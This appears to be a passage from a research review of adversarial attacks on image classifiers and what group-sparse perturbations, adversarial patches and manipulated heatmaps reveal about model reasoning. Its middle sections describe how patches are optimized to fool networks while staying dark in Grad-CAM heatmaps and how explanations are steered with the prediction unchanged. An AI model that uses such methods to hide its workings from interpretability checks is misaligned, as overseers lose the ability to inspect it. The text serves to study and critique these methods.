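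In Xu and colleagues' opening example, the attack has to make the model classify an ostrich as a unicycle. The L2 perturbation changes almost every block, while StrAttack's is concentrated in a region that, according to the paper, matches the frame of a unicycle. If so, the attack worked by adding evidence for the target, and the region shows where the picture could most easily be made to pass for a unicycle rather than why the model had answered "ostrich". The same reading fits an example in which a handwritten 4 is classified as a 3, because the strongest changes trace the shape of a 3. When a goose is classified as a sorrel horse, the changes fall on the goose's head and may instead remove evidence for the goose.

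Xu and colleagues also attacked pictures that contained both the original and the target object, such as a pug and a street sign. In heatmaps from before and after the attack, the evidence for the original object seemed to weaken and the evidence for the target seemed to strengthen. The diffuse L2 attack had a similar effect, so grouping affected how many pixels the attack needed to change more than how it worked.

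They also tested whether the diffuse perturbations were really compact ones surrounded by irrelevant noise. They kept only the largest changes in each L2 perturbation, as many as StrAttack had used, and removed the rest. Only 6.7 per cent of the perturbed images still fooled the network, so the faint changes had helped to fool it. However, a minimal perturbation only just crosses the boundary between classes, so removing almost any useful part of it would restore the original classification. It would have been fairer to strengthen the remaining changes before checking the classification.

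### When grouping moves the attack onto the object

Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, built an attack that works with or without pixel groups. It starts with a sparsity penalty so high that nothing changes, then lowers the penalty in stages. Each stage begins from the previous solution and may add only a limited number of changed values. The search stops when the label flips. No value may change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

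The grouped version counts changed groups instead of changed values. The groups are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that a segmentation algorithm finds. Superpixels tend to follow the outlines of objects, so a perturbation made of them will often seem to follow object boundaries, wherever it falls.

In targeted attacks on ImageNet images, the ungrouped version changed 2,706 values on average. The grouped version changed 7,711, in about 9 of 423 groups, so compact perturbations are not the ones that change the fewest values.

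The two versions also differed in where they changed the image. Zhu and colleagues report that single-pixel perturbations sometimes fell outside the object, because some pixels there had a stronger effect on the answer. The grouped search selects the groups with the largest combined effect, and these generally covered the most distinctive parts of the object.

Penalising pixels in groups can move a perturbation from the background to an object without any change in the model. Suppose one background pixel has a sensitivity of 5 and its neighbours have none, while four adjacent pixels on a bird have a sensitivity of 3 each. A search that penalises each pixel separately changes the background pixel, because 5 is more than 3. Under StrAttack's penalty, a block's effect per unit of penalty is the Euclidean length of its sensitivities. This is 5 for the background block and √(4 × 3²) = 6 for the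 bird, so the grouped search changes the bird. Each search finds the most sensitive pixel or block, as it was set to do, but a person who saw only the grouped result would not learn that the most sensitive pixel was in the background.

A group penalty limits what one can conclude when a perturbation lands on the object, because it favours areas where many neighbouring pixels each have a moderate effect. Objects may be such areas because they have dense detail. Which of the 423 groups the search selects still depends on the model's responses to the image, and the selection can sometimes reveal something unexpected.

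Zhu and colleagues give one possible case, a photograph of a killer whale and its trainer. They suggest that the perturbation reflects a correlation between whales and trainers in the training data, and a heatmap for "killer whale" seemed to support this. But the attack's target class was "face powder", which people wear, so the attack could alter the trainer even if the model ignores trainers when it recognises whales. The heatmap is better evidence than the perturbation because it concerns the original class. Covering the trainer and measuring the score for "killer whale" would test the idea directly, as blurring the spoon did for "chocolate sauce".

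### A region that grows from its first pixels

StrAttack's blocks and the superpixels are both fixed before the search begins. Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2023), in *GSE*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, let the groups form during the search. Their attack has two phases:

1. **Choose the region.** Every pixel starts with the same penalty, which depends on the square root of the change. This makes small changes relatively expensive, so most pixels do not change at all. After each step, the algorithm lowers the penalty for pixels near those that have already changed and raises it for all others.
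2. **Minimise the change.** The algorithm keeps only the pixels whose penalty has ended below its starting value. Within that region, it looks for a perturbation that changes the answer and has a small Euclidean length.

The first phase strongly favours whichever pixels change early. In the ImageNet settings, each of its 50 steps divides the penalty on a pixel far from any change by 0.9, so a pixel that stays far away throughout ends with a penalty almost 200 times its starting value. For a pixel in the middle of a fully changed area, the penalty halves at every step. The earliest changes occur where the gradient is steepest, and the changed region spreads from there. A second region that would have worked equally well may never be used if its gradient was slightly weaker at the start. Sadiku and colleagues call this phase a heuristic.

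The two measures of the results were the number of changed pixels and the number of separate clusters those pixels form. ResNet50 is a widely used image network, and a vision transformer divides the picture into square patches before processing it. The robustly trained model learned from perturbed images, following the method of Mądry and colleagues.

| ImageNet model and attack | GSE: pixels | GSE: clusters | StrAttack: pixels | StrAttack: clusters |
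|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, untargeted | 1,629 | 8.4 | 7,265 | 15.3 |
| Vision transformer, untargeted | 941 | 5.1 | 3,589 | 10.8 |
| ResNet50, targeted, average | 12,014 | 14.6 | 15,071 | 18.0 |
| Robustly trained ResNet50, untargeted | 14,246 | 9.2 | 16,163 | 13.5 |

The untargeted attack on ResNet50 changes about 1.8 per cent of an image's 89,401 pixels. The paper's text gives 0.5 per cent, which does not match its table. The changed pixels amount to eight or nine spots, each with the area of a 14 × 14 square. That is few enough for a person to inspect each spot and ask what it covers.

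Targeted attacks are much less selective, changing 13 per cent of the image on average. The amount depends heavily on the target. With ten random targets per image, the easiest required changing 3,516 pixels on average and the hardest 21,675, almost a quarter of the image. An explanation of the model's original label should not grow sixfold when the researcher picks a different wrong label, so these perturbations more plausibly describe what it takes to move the image from one class to another.

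The attack on the robustly trained ResNet50 succeeded on 98.5 per cent of images. It produced about as many clusters as the attack on the ordinary model, but they covered nearly nine times the area, and the perturbation vector was about nine times as long. The number of clusters is therefore a poor measure of how much of the image had to change.

Sadiku and colleagues also ran an experiment, presented as a test of their settings, that separates the effect of the penalty from that of the model. When they lengthened the first phase from 10 to 100 steps while attacking the same ResNet50 on 1,000 images, the average number of clusters fell from 16.3 to 4.4. The attack succeeded every time, the number of changed pixels stayed between 1,260 and 1,558, and the Euclidean length hardly changed. The same model can be fooled by sixteen small spots or by four larger ones, with perturbations of about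 the same overall size. Finding four spots is therefore not enough to infer that the model bases its answer on four parts of the image.

### Compact by which measure

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, present a newer method called ATOS. It uses overlapping windows, and its penalty for each window is

1 − exp(−(sum of squared changes in the window) / 2σ²).

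When σ is small, each window's term in the penalty is close to 0 if the window is untouched and close to 1 if it has changed noticeably, so the total approximates the number of windows touched. The search starts with a large σ, which makes the penalty smooth and easy to minimise, then reduces σ in stages. An optional term keeps the largest single change small.

The overlap between windows makes the changes cluster. On ImageNet, the windows are 16 × 16 pixels and move two pixels at a time, so a pixel away from the edge belongs to 64 windows. Once that pixel has changed, changing a second pixel two places to its right affects only 8 new windows, while changing one far away affects 64. The method therefore strongly favours neighbouring changes, even though it has no fixed blocks.

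ATOS and GSE each do well on the quantity they penalise. In untargeted attacks on a small vision transformer, ATOS changed 860 pixels and GSE changed 374. But when Heshmati and colleagues counted how many 8 × 8 windows contained a change, ATOS's changes fell in 860 windows and GSE's in 1,107. Which perturbation is more compact depends on the measure, and there is no particular reason to think either measure matches how the model divides up the image.

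### The interpretability score

The main quantitative support for calling these attacks explainable is the interpretability score, which Xu and colleagues introduced and the GSE and ATOS papers also use. It compares the perturbation with an adversarial saliency map, which is computed from two gradients of the attacked model. The first step is to find the input values where an increase would both raise the target's score and lower the original class's score. The map multiplies the two rates of change at those values and is zero elsewhere. A threshold then keeps the highest entries, for example the top 10 per cent, as a mask. The score is

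(Euclidean length of the perturbation inside the mask) / (Euclidean length of the whole perturbation).

A score of 1 means that the entire perturbation lies inside the mask. Sadiku and colleagues take a score near 1 to mean that the attack mainly changes pixels "crucial for the class prediction". But the map only measures how sensitive the model is to each pixel, which does not establish that the model relies on those pixels.

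The comparison is also partly circular. StrAttack lowers the original class's score relative to the target's, so at the start of the search its gradient at each value is the sum of the same two effects that the map multiplies. Values with high entries in the map are therefore among the most useful for the attack to change. A high score in this comparison shows that the finished perturbation still resembles the gradient at the original image, not that it matches an independent account of what the model uses.

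The four-weight model illustrates the problem. If the signs of the inputs are reversed so that increases help the attack, the map ranks the inputs by the size of their weights. A mask that keeps only the top quarter contains input 1. With this mask, the L1 perturbation scores 1, the group perturbation 0.89, the L2 perturbation 0.8 and the L-infinity perturbation 0.5. These scores differ only because of the choice of norm, since the model is the same. The L1 perturbation scores 1 even when input 1 contributed nothing to the answer.

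The score also needs a baseline. If the mask covers a tenth of the values, a perturbation of equal strength everywhere would score √0.1, or about 0.32, even though it singles out no part of the image.

Sadiku and colleagues found that GSE scored higher than StrAttack, and that grouped attacks generally scored higher than attacks that minimise the number of individual pixels changed. One of the latter, Sparse-RS, is a black-box method that searches without access to the model's gradients, so it is unsurprising that its perturbations match a gradient map less well. In their own comparison with the L2 attack, Xu and colleagues wrote that StrAttack's improvement seemed "not significant", though it achieved this with far fewer pixels.

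### Evidence in the position of the regions

Their second comparison, which replaced the gradient map with a class activation map, is more informative. A class activation map multiplies the activations at each position of the network's last convolutional layer by the weights for a class. Apart from a possible constant, the values at all positions add up to the class score. The map therefore shows how much each part of the layer contributes to the current answer, which is closer to what the model relies on than a gradient is.

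On 500 ImageNet images, StrAttack scored 0.77 on this version and the L2 attack scored 0.65. The score is a ratio of lengths, so squaring it gives a rough share of the total squared change inside the highlighted area, about 59 per cent for StrAttack and 42 per cent for the L2 attack. Grouping appears to move the perturbation towards places that contribute to the original answer, although about two fifths of StrAttack's squared change still lies elsewhere. The comparison is coarse because each position in the last layer responds to a large part of the picture.

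The rest of the evidence from class activation maps consists of selected examples. Zhu and colleagues show six images. Sadiku and colleagues show a few more, including some whose target is "airship" or "golf cart", and say the perturbations cover the most distinctive areas of the objects. These examples show that the match can be good, but not how often it is. Even a reliable match with the object would have the same weakness as the localisation tests.

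The positions of the changed pixels can reveal things about a model that have nothing to do with objects. When Heshmati and colleagues attacked a vision transformer, the changed pixels followed the square patches into which the network divides the image, even in versions of the attack without the group-wise sparsity penalty. The pattern must therefore have come from the model. It reflects how the network processes a picture, but it would mislead anyone looking for the features of a chickadee.

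Tests on other networks suggest that much of what these perturbations contain is specific to one model. If a grouped perturbation added something that classifiers in general would label an airship, it should fool other networks too. GSE's targeted attacks on ResNet50 succeeded against VGG19 in 15.4 per cent of cases and against Swin-V2-B, a newer transformer, in 5.2 per cent. This is only moderate evidence, because a perturbation that barely fools one network may contain a recognisable feature that is too weak to fool another.

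### The claim about robustly trained models

Heshmati and colleagues accept that the perturbations of ordinary models lie only partly on the object and are not meaningful to the human eye. For robustly trained models, however, they argue that ATOS produces counterfactual explanations, because it replaces key regions of the original object with recognisable features of the target class.

Heshmati and colleagues tested this on two models that rank highly on a public robustness benchmark, a transformer and a convolutional network. The evidence is a single figure with two randomly chosen ImageNet images, each attacked on both models with ATOS, StrAttack, GSE and an older method called FWnucl. All the perturbations were visible. Heshmati and colleagues judged FWnucl's to be noise-like and StrAttack's to be meaningful only in some cases, which did not include the picture of a slug. They found GSE's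 more meaningful than StrAttack's, but GSE sometimes failed to change the model's answer. ATOS always succeeded, and in the untargeted attacks the new label was close in meaning to the old one.

Two images are too few to establish a general advantage, and no independent viewers rated the results. The paper's tables of success rates and changed pixels cover only ordinary models. The figure also doesn't include an ungrouped attack on the same two models, so the effect of grouping can't be separated from that of the robust training.

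In the figure, the same target, "snail", led to different edits on the two models, which Heshmati and colleagues attribute to the models' different perspectives on the image. But repeated searches on one model can also give very different results, as the random restarts of Mądry and colleagues did. To support the explanation, the edits would have to differ more between the two models than between repeated runs on the same one.

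## A small patch that decides the answer, and heatmaps that miss it

Group-sparse attacks search for which regions to change, so the location of the changes can be evidence of what the model relies on. With an adversarial patch, the researcher picks the region in advance and the search determines only its contents. The patch's location is therefore a poor guide to which regions the model normally relies on, but the patch is useful for testing heatmaps. Since nothing outside the patch has changed, the researcher knows the patch caused the new answer and can check whether a heatmap highlights it.

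### One sticker for many scenes

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and the image network VGG16 classified the photograph as "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. They then put a printed sticker on the table, and the network classified the new photograph as "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence.

The sticker had to work in scenes its makers had never seen, so they optimised its average effect across images. At each step, they pasted the current patch into a random training image, at a random position, size and rotation, then adjusted its pixels to make the target class more probable. A pattern that depends on one background raises that probability with that background but lowers it with others, so the averaging removes it.

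A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, was much less effective than the patch. Brown and colleagues also made the patch resemble a tie-dye pattern, and it kept much of its effectiveness. Since very different patterns can produce the same answer, the look of one patch does not uniquely describe what the model treats as a toaster.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because a classifier must give a single label to a picture that may contain several things. The classifier learns to pick the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) similarly describes the patch as inserting a high-confidence "deep net toaster" that overrides the other classes. If this is right, the evidence for the banana is still present but outweighed. Brown and colleagues therefore expected a system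 that labels each object separately to report a toaster at the patch without changing its labels for the rest of the scene.

### Noise on two per cent of the image

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, estimate that the patches of Brown and colleagues had to cover about 10 per cent of the image, or about 35 per cent if disguised, to succeed in about 90 per cent of cases. Their own noise was a square of 42 × 42 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, or about 2 per cent of its area. They placed it near a corner, off the main object, and attacked Inception v3, another ImageNet network.

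They first optimised the noise for one image and one position, and allowed values outside the range an image file can hold. The network gave the target class at least 90 per cent confidence in 79 per cent of attempts, and stopped predicting the original class in 98 per cent. But when they shifted the noise by a single pixel, the original class returned with high confidence. The noise is therefore unlikely to work as a small picture of the target, because such a picture would still work after the shift.

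They then optimised each patch over 100 images and random positions, as Brown and colleagues had done, and tested 14 target classes on 100 new images. With unrestricted values, the model's top answer was the target in 89 per cent of cases and was never the original class. With ordinary pixel values, the top answer was the target in 74.1 per cent. Many of these patches looked a little like their targets, with fur, eyes or a recognisable outline. Such features help on any background, so a search over many backgrounds favours them.

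Success also depended on both the patch's target class and the class of the image. Patches for "baseball" usually received an average score above 0.9, while patches for "volcano" rarely exceeded 0.3. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a class with a distinctive local texture fits into a small square more easily than one defined by its overall structure. Almost no patch worked on pictures of academic gowns, where the average score rounds to zero for 12 of the 14 targets.

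All these patches are compact because the optimiser could change only a compact area, and they sit in corners or at random positions because the researchers put them there. A patch that succeeds in a corner shows that the network can be sensitive to what appears there, but not that it uses the corner when it classifies ordinary photographs.

### A perturbation that misses the cause

Karmon and colleagues then tried to undo the attack by following the gradient to change pixels anywhere in each attacked image until the network's answer changed back. The resulting change is itself an adversarial perturbation, and the patch is known to have caused the answer it reverses. If such perturbations fell on what the model relies on, this one should have fallen on the patch.

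The strongest part of the repair rarely overlapped the noise. Across 2,800 attacked images, the 42 × 42 square where the repair was strongest overlapped it at all in 0.13 to 5.4 per cent of cases, depending on the measure of strength and the type of noise. A randomly placed square would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7 per cent of the time. When an attack made the model classify a sports car as an "iPod", the repair strengthened the front of the car and left the patch almost unchanged.

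Karmon and colleagues conclude that the network does not recognise the patch as the source of the error, and that the patch is not especially salient to it, contrary to what Brown and colleagues had proposed. But the two papers use "salient" differently. Brown and colleagues mean that the network relies on the patch as strong evidence, while the repair used by Karmon and colleagues measures sensitivity. As with the L1 attack on the four-weight model, adding evidence for a car was easier than removing the evidence for an iPod. Both papers can therefore be right, and the experiment is strong evidence against reading a perturbation as a map of what produced the answer.

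### Testing heatmaps on a known region

Methods designed to explain an answer might do better. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) took 112 of their own photographs, which Inception v3 could not have seen in training, and divided each into regions by colour. They attacked up to ten regions per image, one at a time, each time trying to make the model answer "wolf spider", and 608 attacks succeeded. Because the same photograph appears with different regions attacked, a method cannot score well by always marking the main object.

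They compared three methods:

- The **plain gradient** scores each pixel by its sensitivity, as in the simplest saliency maps.
- **Guided backpropagation** also computes a gradient, but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives sharper maps.
- **LIME** divides the image into segments of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them and records how the score changes. It then fits a linear model to the results and ranks the segments by their weights.

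For each attack, Göpfert and colleagues took LIME's top segment, then its top two, and so on up to 20, and compared each set with the same number of top pixels from the other methods. Their main measure was the Jaccard index, the shared area divided by the combined area, as in the localisation test. On a ranking from 1 (best) to 3, LIME averaged 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and the plain gradient 2.58. They report that all three clearly beat a random selection of pixels.

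The ranks show the order of the methods but not how much of the region each one found. The comparison also favours LIME, which searches for and marks whole segments. Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, point out that gradient maps spread their scores over many scattered pixels, so they overlap poorly with a solid region even if they are brightest there. They therefore averaged the absolute pixel scores within each segment, so that every method ranked the same segments.

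They ran two tests. In the first, they attacked a whole input, used an explanation method to pick the three most important segments, and kept the perturbation only in those. If the segments explained the new answer, the reduced perturbation should still change the answer. They started with a network that detects singing in short excerpts of music, where a segment is a rectangle of time and pitch. Keeping the perturbation only in LIME's three segments changed the answer for 32 per cent of excerpts with singing and 41 per cent of those without. Choosing the segments where the perturbation was largest changed the answer much more often.

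For images, they compared 13 methods on five ImageNet networks. The table gives the share of images whose label changed when the perturbation was kept in only three of about 11 segments. The last column shows results for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 25 noisy copies of the image.

| Network | LIME | Guided backpropagation | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5% | 60.2% | 57.8% | 54.3% |
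| VGG16 | 55.4% | 49.4% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7% | 36.2% | 27.1% | 34.3% |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8% | 19.4% | 22.8% | 28.1% |
| Inception v3 | 40.9% | 27.9% | 26.5% | 35.4% |

On images, the methods did at least as well as choosing the segments with the largest perturbation. This probably reflects the attacks more than the methods. The image attack changed pixels in equal steps up to a common limit, so the size of a change was a poor guide to its effect. The audio attack also penalised the perturbation's total energy, which favours large changes only where they work.

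A low figure in this test does not always mean that the heatmap was wrong, because a perturbation spread over the whole input may need more than three segments to change the answer. Hoedt and colleagues' second test avoids this problem by perturbing only one, three or five segments and keeping the cases where this changed the answer. Each method was then used to select the same number of segments. When a single segment was responsible, LIME found it in less than half of the audio cases, and all 13 methods missed it in most of the image cases. So heatmaps contain some information about the cause, as Göpfert and colleagues found, but not enough for a reader to trust the top-ranked region.

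### When a correct heatmap should mark the patch

These tests assume that a correct heatmap marks the changed region. The two images are identical everywhere else, so the change in the answer must come from that region. But a heatmap usually explains why the model gave its answer, not why the answer changed, and the reasons can differ.

Suppose a picture shows a dog and a cat, and the model's scores are 5 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". A patch in the corner lowers the "dog" score to 3 and leaves the "cat" score alone, so the model's answer changes to "cat". A correct heatmap for the "cat" score should still mark the cat, because the patch didn't change that score. The patch should appear in a heatmap for the difference between the two scores.

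The assumption is also doubtful when the patch works only in combination with its surroundings, like the noise that stopped working when it was shifted by one pixel. Similarly, Göpfert and colleagues note that the network in their experiments uses the entire image, so pixels outside the attacked region can contribute to both the old label and the new one.

The heatmap also depends on the choice of reference point. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image to the actual one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the two images at that pixel. If the reference is the unattacked image, every pixel outside the patch scores zero because it has not changed. If the reference is a black image, as in Hoedt and colleagues' work, pixels anywhere can score highly, but a black pixel inside the patch scores zero whatever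 its effect.

The assumption is safest when the target is a class with no support in the original picture and the patch covers none of the main object. The patch must then have supplied or triggered nearly all the evidence for the new class. (Researchers have also tested heatmaps on trojans, where they plant the cause during training.)

### Patches that heatmaps overlook

*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) came close to these conditions. The researchers put a patch covering 8.2 per cent of the image in a corner and picked the target class at random from ImageNet's 999 wrong classes. They computed a Grad-CAM heatmap for the target class and measured the share of its heat inside the patch. For ordinary patches on VGG19, that share was 76 per cent, so Grad-CAM located the cause well.

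They then optimised patches to both change the answer and keep the heatmap dark at the patch. The last network in the table, GAIN, had extra training to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate.

| Network | Heat inside an ordinary patch | Heat inside a hidden patch | Hidden patch produces the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.3% | 6.8% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 93.6% |
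| GAIN | 37.9% | 3.2% | 94.7% |

A uniform heatmap would put 8.2 per cent of its heat inside the patch, so Grad-CAM no longer showed that the patch caused the prediction. On VGG19, the hidden patches produced the target class less often than ordinary patches, which did so almost every time.

Grad-CAM missed some patches that were not designed to hide from it. Subramanya and colleagues made one patch for each of 20 classes, each meant to work on any image. The "bus" patch produced its target class in 92.6 per cent of cases, with no measurable heat inside the patch. The "plant" patch did so in 98.7 per cent of cases, with 1.1 per cent of the heat. A dark area in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the area did not matter.

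One likely reason is that Grad-CAM uses a late layer in which each position responds to a large part of the picture, so a patch in one corner can change activations far away. The map may correctly show where that layer holds the evidence for "soccer ball", even though nothing at the same place in the photograph caused it.

A method that tests the image directly was harder to evade. Subramanya and colleagues covered small areas with a black box and recorded how far the target's score fell. On GAIN, this method put 80 per cent of the heat inside ordinary patches and 32 per cent inside patches optimised to evade Grad-CAM. The 32 per cent is still far more than a patch of that size would receive by chance, although they describe these patches as hidden from this method too. They did not report patches optimised against this method.

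### Heatmaps that change while the answer stays

The reverse manipulation keeps the answer the same and changes the explanation. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) call an interpretation fragile if an image can be altered to produce a substantially different heatmap while looking the same and keeping its label. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. All three were fragile on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Influence functions, which explain an answer by identifying the training images that affected it most, were also fragile.

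Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new heatmap in advance. With barely visible changes, they gave a picture of a dog the heatmap of a cat. In another example, they made the heatmap spell out that the explanation had been manipulated. They tested six explanation methods on VGG16, with 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the full set of output values stayed almost the same.

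Subramanya and colleagues object that in experiments like Ghorbani's, the altered image may contain stronger evidence for the same label in a new place, in which case the heatmap should move. The objection also applies to language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026) found in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that paraphrases change the internal features used to explain a model's processing, but the smallest paraphrases also changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21 per cent of cases. The objection is less convincing against the heatmap that spelled out a sentence, since the network is unlikely to have based the label "dog" on evidence shaped like writing.

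On a simpler reading, the plain gradient heatmap of the altered image still describes the model's sensitivity accurately, because it is the correct gradient at that image. The mistake is to treat it as a stable account of why the model answered "dog".

### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the instability geometrically. All the images that receive the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who wants to keep the score constant moves along the surface. The gradient's direction hardly changes if the surface is nearly flat, but even a short move can change it a lot if the surface bends sharply.

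A circle shows the size of the effect. Moving a distance s along a circle of radius r turns the perpendicular by s/r radians. On a circle of radius 1, turning it by 90 degrees takes a move of 1.57, but on a circle of radius 0.01 it takes only 0.0157. The curvature is 1/r, and for a smooth network Dombrowski and colleagues prove the corresponding limit:

change in the normalised gradient ≤ largest curvature × distance moved along the surface.

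Most image networks use ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The switch at zero creates kinks in the surface where the curvature is unbounded. Ghorbani and colleagues offer the same intuition, that a tiny step near a transition between two linear regions can turn the gradient from horizontal to vertical. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates how gradients change abruptly in a network with high curvature and gradually in one with low curvature.

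As a remedy, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, but only while computing the heatmap, so the model's predictions stay the same. A parameter β sets how sharply the curve bends, and the limit on the heatmap's change is proportional to β. When they lowered β on manipulated images, the original heatmaps reappeared for all six methods. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could target the smoothed heatmap directly, but this was substantially harder. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but took more computation, because it needs a separate pass through the network for each noisy copy of the image.

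Smoothing therefore corrects the instability fairly well for the perturbation sizes tested, but this does not show that the restored heatmap is correct. A method that marked the centre of every image would be perfectly stable and explain nothing. The smoothed heatmap also describes a slightly different network from the one that gave the answer.

The tests by Hoedt and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether smoothing helps to find a known cause. In the table of label changes, SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient on four of the five networks, with the largest gain, 9 percentage points, on Inception v3, but it did worse on AlexNet and never matched LIME. The unsmoothed methods were usually slightly better at identifying the exact segments that had changed.

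### Newer models and weaker attackers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks from before 2018 and gave attackers full access to the model. Later work has relaxed both conditions. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, altered heatmaps in a single step by blending faint traces of another image into the original, using only the model's predictions and explanations. At the same blending strength, this changed the heatmaps of a ResNet and a vision transformer far more than random noise did, and it affected the transformer more.

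The added traces came from an image of the model's second-choice class, specifically the parts that mattered most for that class. They may have added real evidence, so the objection of Subramanya and colleagues is especially strong here. Some of the changed heatmaps may have correctly reflected the new material.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) studies CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. CLIP's heatmaps show how closely each part of an image matches a phrase. In one example, the researchers made the heatmap highlight the wall behind a bench instead of the bench, while the model still answered "bench".

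The average effect was smaller than in the examples. Babadi and Karimipour compared the highest-scoring parts of the heatmap before and after the attack, using the same overlap measure as Göpfert and colleagues. On ImageNet the overlap was 0.45 to 0.55, so 62 to 71 per cent of the top-scoring parts stayed the same. On Flickr30k, a set of everyday photographs with captions, 84 to 93 per cent stayed the same. Two of the three ImageNet models' overall representations of the image also shifted noticeably (a cosine similarity of about 0.81, where 1 means no change in direction), so the answer was more stable than the processing that produced it.

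Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, extended the attack to detectors of AI-generated songs. Instead of relying only on a norm to keep the perturbation small, they penalised any part of it loud enough to be heard over the music. On 100 recordings, they could distort the heatmaps without changing the detector's verdict. This worked for both Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. Software that estimates sound quality rated the altered recordings highly, but the paper reports no tests with listeners.

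Of the three detectors Kitłowski and colleagues tested, the easiest to manipulate overall was a transformer, which is an attention-based model. The hardest was also attention-based, and the convolutional network came in between. They conclude that attention-based models are more vulnerable to this kind of steering than convolutional ones, but the ranking does not support such a simple division. Dense rock and electronic tracks were easier to attack than sparse classical or acoustic ones, probably because loud, busy sound can hide a larger perturbation.

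## What the noise carries: useful patterns or interference between features

The location of a perturbation is often a poor guide to what a model relies on, but its pattern could still contain something the model learned from its data. The pattern usually looks like noise to a person. On one account, this noise consists of faint patterns that are more common in pictures of some classes than of others. On a more recent account, it exploits overlaps between features, which arise because the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

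### Patterns too faint to see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that classifiers are vulnerable because they learn non-robust features. These features predict the label in the data, but a tiny change to the input can reverse their correlation with it. The paper's definitions are for two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted so that its average is zero.

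- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) over the data is above zero.
- It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker has changed every image, within a set limit, to make y × f as low as possible.
- A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

Such features can be very reliable. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.005 brighter than the midpoint in pictures of cats and 0.005 darker in pictures of dogs, while each varies independently by about 0.1 from picture to picture. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the two apart. But the sum of all the pixels, measured from the midpoint, averages +50 for cats and −50 for dogs. It typically varies by only 10 (0.1 × √10,000), so its sign almost always identifies the animal correctly. An attacker who darkens every pixel of a cat picture by 0.01, less than three steps of an 8-bit file, moves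 the sum from +50 to −50.

Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a sum like this one. If photographs contain such patterns, classifiers would probably learn them, and perturbations that look meaningless would change evidence the classifiers use.

### Training on wrong labels only

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues checked whether a network could learn to classify ordinary photographs from perturbations alone:

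1. Train a standard classifier, a ResNet-50, on the normal training set.
2. Pick a wrong target class for each training image. In one version the target is random (and occasionally the true class). In the other it is fixed by the true class, so that every image gets the next class on the list.
3. Perturb the image until the classifier assigns it to the target class, keeping the perturbation's Euclidean length small.
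4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. Test it on normal, unperturbed images with their correct labels.

The limit on the perturbation's length was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. Both limits allow an average change of about two brightness steps out of 255.

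| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. Results on Restricted ImageNet are harder to judge because 118 of its 203 original classes are dogs, so a network that always answered "dog" could score about 58 per cent. But training on either relabelled set would not lead a network to do this, because random relabelling makes all labels about equally common and fixed relabelling gives the many dog pictures a different label.

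Above-chance accuracy is informative because the test images contain no perturbations. With random relabelling, what a person sees in a training picture does not predict its label, so the new network can learn the labels only from the perturbations. If the "cat" perturbations exploited a quirk of the first network that had no counterpart in photographs of cats, the new network would learn to detect that quirk, find it in none of the test images, and score about 10 per cent. It scored 63.3 per cent, so something it learned from the "cat" perturbations must also be present in ordinary photographs of cats.

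The signal that a perturbation carries need not be a non-robust feature. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a visible feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes any link between this feature and the label. But a perturbation that moves the feature by 0.1 towards the assigned class creates a weak link, and a network could learn the visible feature from it.

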